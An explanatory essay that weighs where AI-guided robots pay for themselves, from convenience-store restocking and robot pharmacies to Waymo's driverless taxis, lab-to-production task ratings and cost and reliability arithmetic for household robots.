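
The robots may have saved little human time. If a store sells 1,000 drinks a day and an employee takes five seconds to put each one in place, restocking takes 83 minutes. A robot that cut this by 70%, as FamilyMart expects of the newest model, would save 58 minutes, less than the operators' 69 minutes. The store would still save money, because an hour of work costs about $8 in Tokyo and less than $2 in Manila. After paying the operators, it would have about $5.60 a day, or $2,000 a year, to spend on the robot. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed five seconds, and the operators may have had other duties.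 But a large part of the saving could come from moving the work to a country with lower wages.

The fleet also grew slowly. In 2022, Telexistence planned to put robots in 300 stores, and three years later it had them in only slightly more, including some from another chain, Lawson. The rollout of its next model, TX GHOST, will test whether demand is any wider. FamilyMart will introduce it from January 2027 in stores across the country that want it, and says it can restock up to 1,800 bottles a day, according to J-CAST ニュース's *ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で* (2026).

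Telexistence (2026) advertises that the model, combined with a "smart shelf", cuts about 70% of a store's daily work, but the figure covers only the time spent restocking drinks. In a store with two people on duty day and night, saving 58 minutes a day would reduce total staff time by 2%. FamilyMart has said that employees will use the time for customer service and shop-floor work, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Telexistence to install AI re-stocking robots in 300 convenience stores across Japan*. That is plausible because many Japanese convenience stores can't find enough staff.

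Master Blaster (2026), in *FamilyMart’s “physical AI” robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan*, points out that FamilyMart's robot only moves drinks from one shelf to another, so somebody may still have to fill the first shelf. Master Blaster also calls the robot quite slow, but doubts that this matters because it can work all night and only has to keep up with sales.

### Galbot's closed pharmacies

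Galbot, the Chinese company whose wheeled factory robot appeared earlier, has gone further by keeping customers out of the shop. In its pharmacies, a two-armed robot takes medicine from the shelves to fill orders from the delivery app Meituan, and a courier collects them. Galbot is also installing small kiosks called Galaxy Space Capsules, where a robot fetches drinks and snacks for customers, who stay outside.

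A pharmacy suits this arrangement well because it is in effect a small warehouse, even though it is on a shopping street. Most medicines come in light, rigid boxes with printed labels, and customers don't put them back in the wrong place.

In 2025 Galbot reported that its robots worked in about ten pharmacies in Beijing and that it planned to expand to 100 across several cities. Counterpoint Research found that Galbot shipped more than 1,100 robots in the first half of 2026, but these include machines for factories, so the number of shops using them must be smaller. Galbot has not published how often people have to help the robots or how many fewer staff each pharmacy needs. Someone still has to deliver the stock, and a pharmacist has to check prescriptions, though they can do this remotely.

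The robots make the most sense at night. A pharmacy that stays open overnight pays someone to wait for a few orders, so even a slow robot can replace a whole shift. If the pharmacy used to close at night, the robot adds a service without taking anyone's job. Counterpoint also describes shops such as unmanned pharmacies as vital places to train robots, so Galbot may value a pharmacy for its data even if the pharmacy makes little money.

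A robot kiosk competes with vending machines, which have sold drinks without staff for decades and have far fewer parts to break. Galbot's robot can handle a wider range of ordinary packages than a vending machine can. It may also sell more drinks because people stop to watch it.

### A salad machine and robot waiters

Restaurants have automated cooking and serving. The American salad chain Sweetgreen opened a restaurant in Naperville, Illinois, in 2023 with a machine called the Infinite Kitchen. A conveyor carries each bowl under a row of tubes, which drop measured amounts of leaves, grains and toppings. Employees still wash, chop and cook the ingredients, fill the tubes and finish the bowls.

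The machine cost Sweetgreen about $500,000. The company reported that the machine reduced labour costs by about seven percentage points of sales. Labour was around 28% of sales across the chain, so the saving was about a quarter of the wage bill. The Naperville restaurant took $2.8 million in its first year. At that level of sales, the machine would save $196,000 a year and pay for itself in just over two and a half years, ignoring repairs. A restaurant with half the sales would need more than five years. Like Kroger's packing centres, the machine needs a high volume of orders to recover its cost.

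Sweetgreen agreed in November 2025 to sell the business that makes the machine to Wonder, another food company, for about $186 million. Sweetgreen kept the right to use the machines. It was losing money and the sale raised cash, so the sale isn't good evidence that the technology had failed.

The Infinite Kitchen moves bowls in a fixed sequence behind a counter, so it needs little AI. Robot waiters have to find their way among customers, but they leave the difficult handling to people. A typical one is a set of trays on wheels that an employee loads in the kitchen and the customer or another employee unloads at the table. Skylark, a Japanese restaurant company, had 3,000 of them in about 2,100 restaurants by the end of 2022. Restaurants with these robots still need people to clear dirty dishes and deal with complaints.

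### Counting service robots

Manufacturers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than a year earlier, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries the announcement from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500 of them, or 47%. Hospitality came second and cleaning third, but the announcement gives no figure for either.

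IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom* reports more than 42,000 hospitality robots in 2024, down 11%, and more than 25,000 cleaning robots, up 34%. It also reports 102,900 logistics robots, the largest group of which carried goods indoors in areas not open to the public.

These numbers can't be projected to 2025. The 2024 figures come from a sample of 294 companies that changes every year, and the federation doesn't scale them up to the whole industry. IFR (2025) strongly advises against comparing one report with another. For example, a 21% rise in logistics sales to 117,500 implies sales of about 97,000 the year before, but the earlier report gave 102,900.

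The name "hospitality" is also misleading, because most of the robots in this group guide visitors, give information or let someone appear remotely on a screen. The category is therefore a poor measure of how much robots cook or serve. Cleaning robots, which mainly clean floors, more clearly replace human work. They succeed for much the same reasons as the Roomba, and a shop can run them after it closes.

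### Labour or attraction?

Many of the newest robots in public places are humanoids, and parks, shops and similar venues accounted for most of the growth in humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026. The largest known group is at Chimelong Spaceship, an indoor theme park in southern China, where more than 300 AgiBot robots began regular service in September. They perform, explain exhibits, guide visitors and sell things at more than 100 points around the park, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026). According to the same article, AgiBot hasn't disclosed how reliably the robots run or how much people control them remotely.

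Some robots that serve customers do work that people already do. A park that buys a robot to sell drinks, for example, may need one fewer seller. But a dancing robot may replace another attraction rather than a person, and a talking robot at a shop entrance often does a job that nobody had before.

A robot that does no useful labour can still be a good purchase if it attracts enough visitors. The basic version of a full-sized humanoid from EngineAI, a company in Shenzhen, costs about $26,600 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*). To repay that in a year, it has to bring in $73 of extra profit a day, which takes 15 additional visitors if each is worth $5. A shopping centre might even hire more staff to serve them, although some would otherwise have gone to other shopping centres. The attraction will also fade as humanoids become common, so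 a venue that bought one to draw crowds will have less reason to replace it.

Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at the think tank New America, told Chan that most humanoids are still for show rather than for practical use. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, also said that many of those sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, according to *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026).

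Spending follows a similar pattern. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* attributes 26% of humanoid sales revenue in 2025 to entertainment and performance and 15% to services and guidance, compared with 23% for manufacturing and logistics combined. So humanoid makers may earn more from open settings than from controlled ones, while their robots replace less labour in the open settings. Comparing a venue's staff hours per visitor before and after the robots arrived would give better evidence of replacement.

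### Self-checkout

Self-checkout has probably changed shop work more than any robot has. The machine is a scanner, a screen and a way to pay. Customers do the hard manual part of the job unpaid, such as finding the barcode on a bag of frozen peas and turning it towards the scanner.

Suppose a cashier takes two minutes to scan a basket of groceries and take the payment. At a self-checkout, the customer needs three minutes, and one employee watches six machines. Paid labour falls from two minutes per basket to half a minute, but the customer now does three minutes of work instead of waiting for two. Employment statistics would show a large gain in productivity because they don't count the customer's work.

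Self-checkout is close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so technology", because the shop needs fewer cashiers but saves little money. It may still save some time for customers who would otherwise have queued.

Theft and mistakes further reduce the savings from self-checkout, because customers have less training than cashiers and sometimes have a reason to scan items incorrectly. Dollar General, an American discount chain with about 20,000 shops, removed self-checkout from roughly 12,000 of them in 2024, mainly to reduce such losses, and put employees back at the tills.

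## Driverless taxis on public roads

Driverless taxis are the strongest counterexample to the claim that robots do useful work in controlled settings before open ones. A taxi company can't stop people from stepping into the road. Yet by November 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was providing more than 500,000 trips a week in American cities, according to the research firm Sacra.

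Factories have used scripted robots since 1961, so the claim that robots arrive first in controlled settings is well supported for robots in general, but much weaker for those guided by AI. If a human driver completes two trips an hour and works 40 hours a week, Waymo's trips would be full-time work for about 6,250 people. By similar rough estimates, Boston Dynamics' box-unloading robots do the work of about 67 people, and the best-known humanoid trials have replaced less than a year of one person's work. Amazon's few thousand robotic arms may do as much work as Waymo's cars, but it is still hard to argue that AI-guided robots are clearly ahead in controlled settings.

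### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo has about 4,000 cars, so each makes about 18 trips a day. Sacra counted 14 cities in early November, a few days after *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) counted 15. The newest services are small. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but just over 50 each in Houston and Orlando.

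California accounts for most of the trips. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's data to put Waymo's rides there at about 357,000 a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It hopes to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

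Waymo is probably still losing a lot of money. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, although the division has other businesses. Sacra estimated Waymo's revenue at $355 million a year in February, when Waymo (2026) was reporting more than 400,000 rides a week. That comes to about $17 a ride. Empty driving adds to the cost. Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand.

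China has driverless taxis on a similar scale. Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu, provided 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week. Its largest early market was Wuhan. Its newest car costs less than $30,000 to build, which works out to less than a dollar per trip if the car makes 18 trips a day for five years, not counting electricity, repairs and staff.

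### Are the cars safe?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
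| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, compares crash rates over the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo's crashes come from reports it has to file with the federal road safety agency. For human drivers, the researchers divide the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same counties, excluding freeways. They then give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. The comparison includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

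Roughly 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers raise the human rate for any injury from about 2.6 to 3.77. This adjustment makes human drivers look worse, but Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes without it. The other two comparisons don't use the adjustment.

The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Professional taxi drivers may do better, but Waymo says there are no public data good enough to test this. The comparison also can't adjust for the time of day, and it covers cities with little snow. It is too early to compare fatal crashes, because average American drivers would have had only about three over this distance. Waymo has an interest in the results, but it publishes the list of crashes so that others can repeat the calculation. The differences are also too large for modest errors to explain.

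### Why driving is easier than housework

A driverless taxi has to avoid touching anything around it. Its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) locate nearby people and vehicles. Many times a second, software predicts where each of them will go over the next few seconds, chooses a path that stays clear of them, and sets the steering angle and speed to follow it.

Brooks' argument that robots lack a sense of touch hardly applies to cars, which don't have to handle objects to do their job. A household robot does, and whether a wet glass slips depends on forces that a camera can't measure. When a car's software can't interpret a situation, the car can also slow down and stop, which is fairly safe, while a robot halfway through lifting a pan of hot oil has no similarly safe option.

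Passengers in a driverless taxi open the door, load their luggage and fasten their seat belts themselves. Waymo has paid couriers from the delivery company DoorDash to shut doors that passengers left open, because the car can't set off with an open door and can't close it itself.

Roads also have lanes, signs, traffic lights and a highway code. Governments spent a century standardising them for human drivers, and Waymo's taxis benefit from that work at almost no cost to the company, whereas a robot in a home has to work in a kitchen that nobody has standardised.

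Before Waymo opens in a new city, specialist drivers map the streets and test the cars there, as they were due to do in Germany, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The map gives the software the expected positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. Every Waymo car in the city can use the same map, whereas a map of somebody's kitchen is useful to only one household.

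The company also limits where the cars go. Herger gives the Dallas service area as 130 square kilometres. Waymo can extend these areas quickly once a service is running. In October it was adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) across five regions within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

### Help from remote staff

When the software can't interpret a scene, such as a lane half closed by roadworks, it can send a question to a remote employee. The employee replies with more information, and the software goes on driving. This takes much less labour than steering a household robot through a chore by remote control.

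Waymo's remote staff helped cars that had stopped in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides, according to Hubbard. If each case took two minutes, the staff spent about 5,400 hours helping. The cars drove 33.3 million miles, which would take 2.2 million hours at an average of 15 miles an hour. On those assumptions, the time spent helping equalled about a quarter of one per cent of the driving time. Waymo needs more staff than those hours imply because some have to be waiting for the next request. In February 2026 it told a US senator that about 70 people were on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars.

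Remote help works badly when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent so many confirmation requests at dark junctions that responses slowed, and stationary cars blocked streets until the company suspended the service. Robots stranded by a power cut in a warehouse don't block public streets.

### How much of the road does Waymo control?

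Waymo controls which roads its cars use and how much information its software has about them beforehand. It can also stop using a difficult kind of road. In 2026 it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months but still served customers on other streets. This is a little like a factory manager leaving an awkward task to people. A household robot has less scope to avoid difficult tasks, because a customer who wants the kitchen cleaned won't be satisfied if it cleans only the hallway.

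But Waymo can't control what other people do on those roads, and no map can show that a child is about to run out from behind a van. Its cars cope well with such events. They were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, whereas 93 would be expected at the average rate for human drivers. Autor's comparison of Google's 2014 car to a train on invisible tracks fits today's cars much less well.

Roads are therefore still open settings, and driverless taxis remain a counterexample to the timing claim. The claim would be much weaker if its defenders counted a mapped road within a fixed service area as a controlled setting, because homes would also count once a company mapped them and limited its robots to certain rooms. A more accurate claim would be that robots arrive earlier where somebody can remove part of the variety and the software can deal with the rest.

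### Eleven years from a driverless ride to 500,000 a week

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, according to Octus' *Waymo seeking up to 3b from private lenders to fuel growth*. The ride counts in this timeline are Sacra's:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project |
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone through Austin in a car with no steering wheel |
| 2017 | Members of the public begin trial rides near Phoenix, with safety drivers |
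| 2018 | A paid service opens there, still mostly with safety drivers |
| 2020 | The public can book cars with no driver in part of the Phoenix area |
| Early 2025 | About 200,000 paid rides a week |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 trips a week |

Going from one impressive ride to a small public service without drivers took five years, and reaching 200,000 rides a week took about another four. This took so long mainly because the most important failures are rare. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million miles. A company would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars did better, so a perfect 20-mile demonstration provides almost no evidence that they do.

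Waymo is also one of the companies that succeeded. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. A Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Cruise had offered paid rides without drivers, but having a working service did not guarantee that the business would survive.

Waymo expanded much faster once its system worked. It served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and had opened in at least eight more cities by November. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company began services in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa earlier in the year and let anyone book a ride there in October. Household robots could likewise take a long time to become useful and then spread more quickly.

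### What has happened to drivers?

The evidence on how driverless taxis affect drivers' work is much weaker than the evidence on crashes. Regulators publish data on Waymo's trips and collisions, but Uber and Lyft hold the detailed records of their drivers' earnings. The market research firm YipitData estimated that Waymo had about a quarter of ride-hailing spending in its San Francisco service area by spring 2025. Some of those passengers might otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, so the estimate doesn't measure how much work drivers lost.

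Hourly earnings can also stay the same when drivers lose work. Suppose drivers in a city work 50,000 hours a week and complete two trips an hour at $12 each, earning $24 an hour. Driverless taxis then take 10,000 of their 100,000 weekly trips. At first the drivers make 1.8 trips an hour and earn $21.60. If some of them leave and total hours fall to 45,000, the rest earn $24 again. A study of hourly pay alone a year later would find no effect, even though drivers had lost a tenth of their work. Most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed, so they wouldn't appear in layoff figures either.

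In 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan asked the authorities to limit Apollo Go's cars, saying they were taking its drivers' income. Apollo Go was charging 4 to 16 yuan for trips that cost 18 to 30 yuan with a human driver. The complaint is plausible, but it came from a competitor. The low fares were also partly subsidised, so the case can't show what would happen if passengers paid the full cost.

A better test would compare drivers' total hours and their earnings after expenses in cities that got driverless taxis early with those in similar cities that got them late. It would also have to count the new jobs in charging, cleaning, repairs and remote help. Until someone does this well, the figure of 6,250 full-time drivers is best read as a rough measure of the work Waymo's cars do. The number of drivers who have lost their livelihoods could be much smaller.

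### Will household robots follow the same path?

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks household robots could improve faster than driverless cars did. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AI now interprets images far better than it did in 2009. He added that a robot can often correct a mistake and learn from it, for example by picking up a towel it has dropped, while a car can't undo a collision. His median estimate was that a robot able to run a household by itself was about five years away.

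Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's driver-assistance AI team, drew a more cautious lesson when he spoke to Patel the same year. He had taken a faultless ride in a Google car around 2014, a decade before the service became common. In his view, each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. But he thought the gap between demonstration and product was especially wide where failure has serious consequences, which is compatible with Levine's view that many chores will need fewer nines.

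Levine is probably right that folding towels doesn't require Waymo's standard of safety. But a household has hundreds of jobs, compared with the single job of driving, and some of them involve glass, hot oil or small children. Figure's robots succeed 56% of the time in unfamiliar homes, so they have yet to reach even 90% reliability there.

Driverless taxis also bring in more money per vehicle to fund a slow rollout than home robots do per unit. At 18 trips a day and $17 a trip, a Waymo car takes in about $110,000 a year, which helps to pay for expensive sensors, maps and remote staff. A household that rents 1X's NEO robot pays about $6,000 a year.

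## What separates the settings where robots pay from those where they do not

Whether a robot pays for itself depends on control over its surroundings, but also on the type of task, the hours the robot works, the help it needs and the damage it does when it fails. Control alone doesn't explain why Waymo's cars work on streets full of people the company can't control, while Kroger closed three packing centres that it controlled almost completely.

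### Fourteen tasks on one scale

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 study from the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain chose 14 tasks from very different kinds of work and rated the best robot they could find for each, whatever its shape. They left out scripted and remotely controlled robots, so an ordinary welding arm doesn't count.

The scale has five stages. At "early research", robots have shown only fragments of the task. At "significant limits in lab", they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. At "validated in lab", they can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions. At the pilot stage, they are in real use, but in a small area or with a narrow scope. At the production stage, they are in commercial use with proven economic value.

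| Stage | Industrial tasks | Household tasks | Navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | None |
| 2. Significant limits in lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | None |
| 3. Validated in lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
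| 4. Pilot | None | None | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| 5. Production | Picking and placing varied items | None | Inspecting things underwater |

### The setting or the task?

Only one of the five industrial tasks, picking and placing, had reached production, and the other four rated no higher than the household tasks. Using the stage numbers as scores, the industrial tasks average 2.6, the household tasks 2.2 and the navigation tasks 4.3. Without picking and placing, the industrial average falls to 2.0, below the household average. These averages are rough, because the stages aren't evenly spaced and another choice of tasks would give different results. Even so, the industrial tasks aren't well ahead of the household ones, as they would be if the setting mattered more than anything else.

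Navigation has the highest ratings, although much of it takes place in open settings. Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater vehicle, inspects cables and the seabed at depths of up to 300 metres, and its maker says it cuts the cost of some jobs by up to 75%. It works in surroundings that nobody has adapted for it, but it only has to move and take pictures, and small errors of position rarely matter. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

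The ratings probably understate the advantage of factories, because some of the tasks are harder as defined than they would be in a factory. To pass, a robot has to assemble furniture it has never trained on, or fit an unfamiliar key into a lock. A factory manager can train the robot on the one part it will handle.

Comparing the same skill in different settings shows how much this helps. No one has tried having a robot connect all the cables inside a PC. But CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, even though the attached cables twist and sag. In laundry work, Dyna Robotics' machine folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% were good enough. Physical Intelligence's robots folded a mix of clothes and succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items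 such as jeans.

A commercial setting seems to help mainly by letting the operator choose an easy version of the task. A laundry business, for example, can give its robot only towels, while a family's laundry also includes jeans. But the setting can't make every task easy. In the best attempt at furniture assembly that Rivière and Denain found, the robot positioned one type of plank and a person did all the screwing.

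Even the one industrial production rating is generous. The definition requires more than 99% reliability across fragile and heavy items, and the evidence for that figure comes from interviews with roboticists. In Amazon's own trial, Vulcan stowed 85.9% of items correctly. Stretch is a better example of commercial success, but it only unloads boxes.

Vulcan can still be worth using at that rate because employees nearby can deal with its failures. A warehouse therefore reduces how reliable the robot needs to be, as well as making it more reliable.

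### Progress since February

Robots have improved quickly on some of these tasks. In February, Rivière and Denain judged Figure's humanoid to be about four times slower than an average worker at sorting packages. In a ten-hour contest in May, a newer model sorted 12,732 packages and a human intern sorted 12,924, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*.

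Figure also livestreamed its robots sorting 88,000 packages in about 72 hours without remote operators, as OODA Loop's *Figure AI's humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* reports. At three seconds per package, one robot would need 73 hours. The livestream featured three robots, so they apparently took turns at one station. If customers also have to rotate three robots through each station, they will need about as many robots as they now need people to cover three shifts.

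Figure reported no failures in the first 24 hours. But an outside engineer saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. She said the robots were doing only a small part of what sorting involves in a real logistics centre. The gain in speed is impressive, but it doesn't yet justify a production rating.

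Reliability has improved too. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a robot foundation model, released in April 2026, that succeeded 99% of the time on average in jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model succeeded 64% of the time, and models without broad training did so 19% of the time. Generalist trained GEN-1 on half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore as they worked, and then needed only about an hour of robot data for each job.

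An hour of robot data could be much cheaper than a new set of fixtures. But the robots repeated the same job, so the results are little evidence of how they would perform in unfamiliar homes. Generalist also acknowledges that some of the tasks it tried fell short of a 99% success rate, and that some jobs need a higher rate.

IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that AgiBot's humanoid had a 99.9% success rate over 140 hours at Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer. Companies now report success rates of 99% or more for narrow, repeated jobs like this one.

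Household robots have also become faster. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids hanging up clothes, taking out rubbish and making a bed together in under two minutes. Rivière and Denain had found in February that companies often sped up their bedroom videos, by as much as ten times.

Reliability in unfamiliar homes is still much lower. Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index found in April that robots still failed at about 88% of household tasks, according to Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026). These results don't necessarily conflict, because Figure had trained its robots for three chores in other places.

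### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot's price is a poor guide to the cost of its work. A more useful measure is the cost per person-hour, meaning the amount of work that a person would do in an hour:

cost per person-hour = (P/L + M + f × w × H) / (v × H)

P is the price of the robot, L its life in years and M its yearly upkeep. H is the hours it runs in a year, v is its speed compared with a person's, f is the share of those hours when it needs help, and w is the helper's hourly wage. The top of the fraction is what the owner spends in a year, and the bottom is the work the robot does.

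Suppose the same robot costs $20,000, lasts four years and needs $2,000 of upkeep a year, and that helpers earn $25 an hour. The other values are also illustrative:

| | Warehouse | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Hours run a year | 5,000 | 700 |
| Speed compared with a person | 50% | 25% |
| Share of time needing help | 5% | 30% |
| Purchase and upkeep per year | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Helpers' wages per year | $6,250 | $5,250 |
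| Work done, in person-hours per year | 2,500 | 175 |
| Cost per person-hour | $5.30 | $70.00 |

Hours of use matter most in this comparison. If the warehouse robot ran for only 700 hours a year, its work would cost $22.50 per person-hour instead of $5.30. The cost would be $17.80 if it needed as much help as the household robot, and $10.60 if it were as slow.

But the household robot needs so much help that it saves no labour. It takes four hours to do one person-hour of work and needs help for 30% of that time, or 1.2 hours, which is longer than the helper would take to do the chore alone. Even if the robot were free, its work would cost $41 per person-hour. A robot saves labour only if the share of time for which it needs help is smaller than its speed as a fraction of a person's.

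Rivière and Denain put the average price of an American cleaner's visit at $175, so a weekly visit costs $9,100 a year. The household robot's 175 person-hours a year come to about 3.4 hours a week, which might be roughly what a cleaner does in one visit. The robot costs more than the cleaner if it needs a helper, at $12,250 a year, but less if it doesn't, at $7,000.

If the household robot needed no help and ran for 2,000 hours a year, its cost would fall to $14 per person-hour. At a quarter of human speed, it would do the equivalent of about 1.4 hours of human housework a day. Many families have that much housework, but a robot that can only fold towels and tidy toys will run out of work long before then, so its maker has to teach it more chores to keep it busy.

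Slowness may matter less at home than these figures suggest. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can take half an hour to fold the laundry and still save its owner's time. If a family has a fixed amount of housework, a robot that is half as fast runs for twice as long, and the yearly cost of owning it hardly changes. The helper's time is again the exception, because if the robot still needs help for 30% of the time, running twice as long doubles the helper's hours.

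A realistic value for f also has to include the paid time that helpers spend waiting between requests, as Waymo's remote staff do.

AI might eventually do some of the helper's job, but it can't yet replace a person who can take over when the robot is stuck. When Anthropic tested AI models as supervisors of robot controllers, the newer models were better at recognising that an action was about to fail. Supervision still made the robot slightly worse at tasks it could already do, although the strongest models improved its performance on tasks it couldn't do alone.

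The formula leaves out the cost of preparing the site. In the illustrative warehouse, the owner could spend about $197,000 per robot on fences, fixtures and software before the robot's work cost as much as a $25-an-hour employee's. This is why companies can afford to rebuild a warehouse around a cheap machine such as a cart. A $200,000 robot, close to the planned price of Agility's next Digit, would already cost $23.30 per person-hour of work, leaving almost no money for changes to the building.

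### Why 99% per step is not enough

A robot can complete a task on video long before it can do so reliably. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots completed household challenges whose designer had expected them to be much harder. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. But according to Rivière and Denain, the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average.

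Small failure rates compound over a long task, as they do along a production line. If a robot completes each step with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, it finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. Emptying a dishwasher with 30 items takes 60 steps if picking up an item and putting it away count as separate steps. At 99% per step, the robot finishes the task only 55% of the time.

The result changes if the robot notices a failure and corrects it. When it recovers from a share r of its failures, the chance of finishing becomes:

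(p + (1 − p) × r)ⁿ

With p at 99%, this gives:

| Steps in the task | No recovery | Recovers from 90% of failures | Recovers from 99% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 60 | 55% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |

Generalist's results fit this pattern. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without human intervention. If it failed at 1% of attempts, it would have about a 1 in 70 million chance of such a run, so it must fail much less often than that on this job. Even a 50% chance would require a success rate of about 99.96%.

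Recovering from mistakes probably contributes a lot to runs like these. In another of Generalist's tests, a robot that had knocked a metal washer out of position in its gripper could put it down and pick it up again, push it partly into a slot to turn it, or use its other hand. A count of human interventions doesn't include slips that the robot corrects itself.

In Figure's home trials, the robot passed the living-room test only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys without a single safety intervention by a person, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. If it succeeded in 56% of these trials and each toy was equally hard, it handled about 96% of toys correctly. Raising that to 99% would lift the success rate for the whole room to 87%. A fairly small improvement on each step could therefore make household robots useful rather than frustrating.

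Some failures, such as a broken glass, can't be corrected. If one failure in ten breaks something, the robot in the dishwasher example will break something in about 6% of loads, or roughly 21 times a year with one load a day. Cooking has the same problem, because burnt food can't be saved.

Factories avoid much of this by dividing work into short, separate tasks. If a robot fails to fold a box, an employee can throw it away and the robot can start on a new one. In a home, the robot often has to work from whatever mess its last mistake left.

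### Safety standards

Industrial robots have a well-established safety standard, ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Under it, companies can protect people with a fence, with sensors that slow or stop the robot when somebody comes near, or by limiting the robot's force so that contact is unlikely to injure anyone. These measures suit machines that are safe once they stop.

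A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal-care robots, such as machines that fetch things or help people walk. These robots have to come close to people who may be frail and have no training, so they can't be fenced off. Evidence about one of these robots is also hard to apply to another. Salvador cites a review of 41 studies in which various kinds of care robots improved depression and quality of life but raised concerns about safety and usability. The review doesn't show that the humanoids now on sale for homes could safely help someone out of bed.

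Robots that balance on two legs don't fit easily into either standard, because cutting the power can make them fall. ISO has been developing another standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. A robot 1.75 metres tall can hit anything within about 1.75 metres when it falls. If the fall takes a second, a person walking towards it covers another 1.6 metres. The robot therefore needs about 3.4 metres of clear space on every side, which a warehouse can provide but few kitchens can.

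BMW had to adapt its plant for the trial of Figure's robot. It added barriers and partitions and improved the 5G coverage, Salvador notes.

According to the World Economic Forum, Shao Tianlan of Mech-Mind said at Davos that cars and chainsaws are dangerous too, and that people use them safely within clear rules and boundaries. But a household robot chooses its own movements, while a chainsaw's user decides where the blade goes, so instructions to the robot's owner can prevent fewer accidents.

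### Europe's new rules

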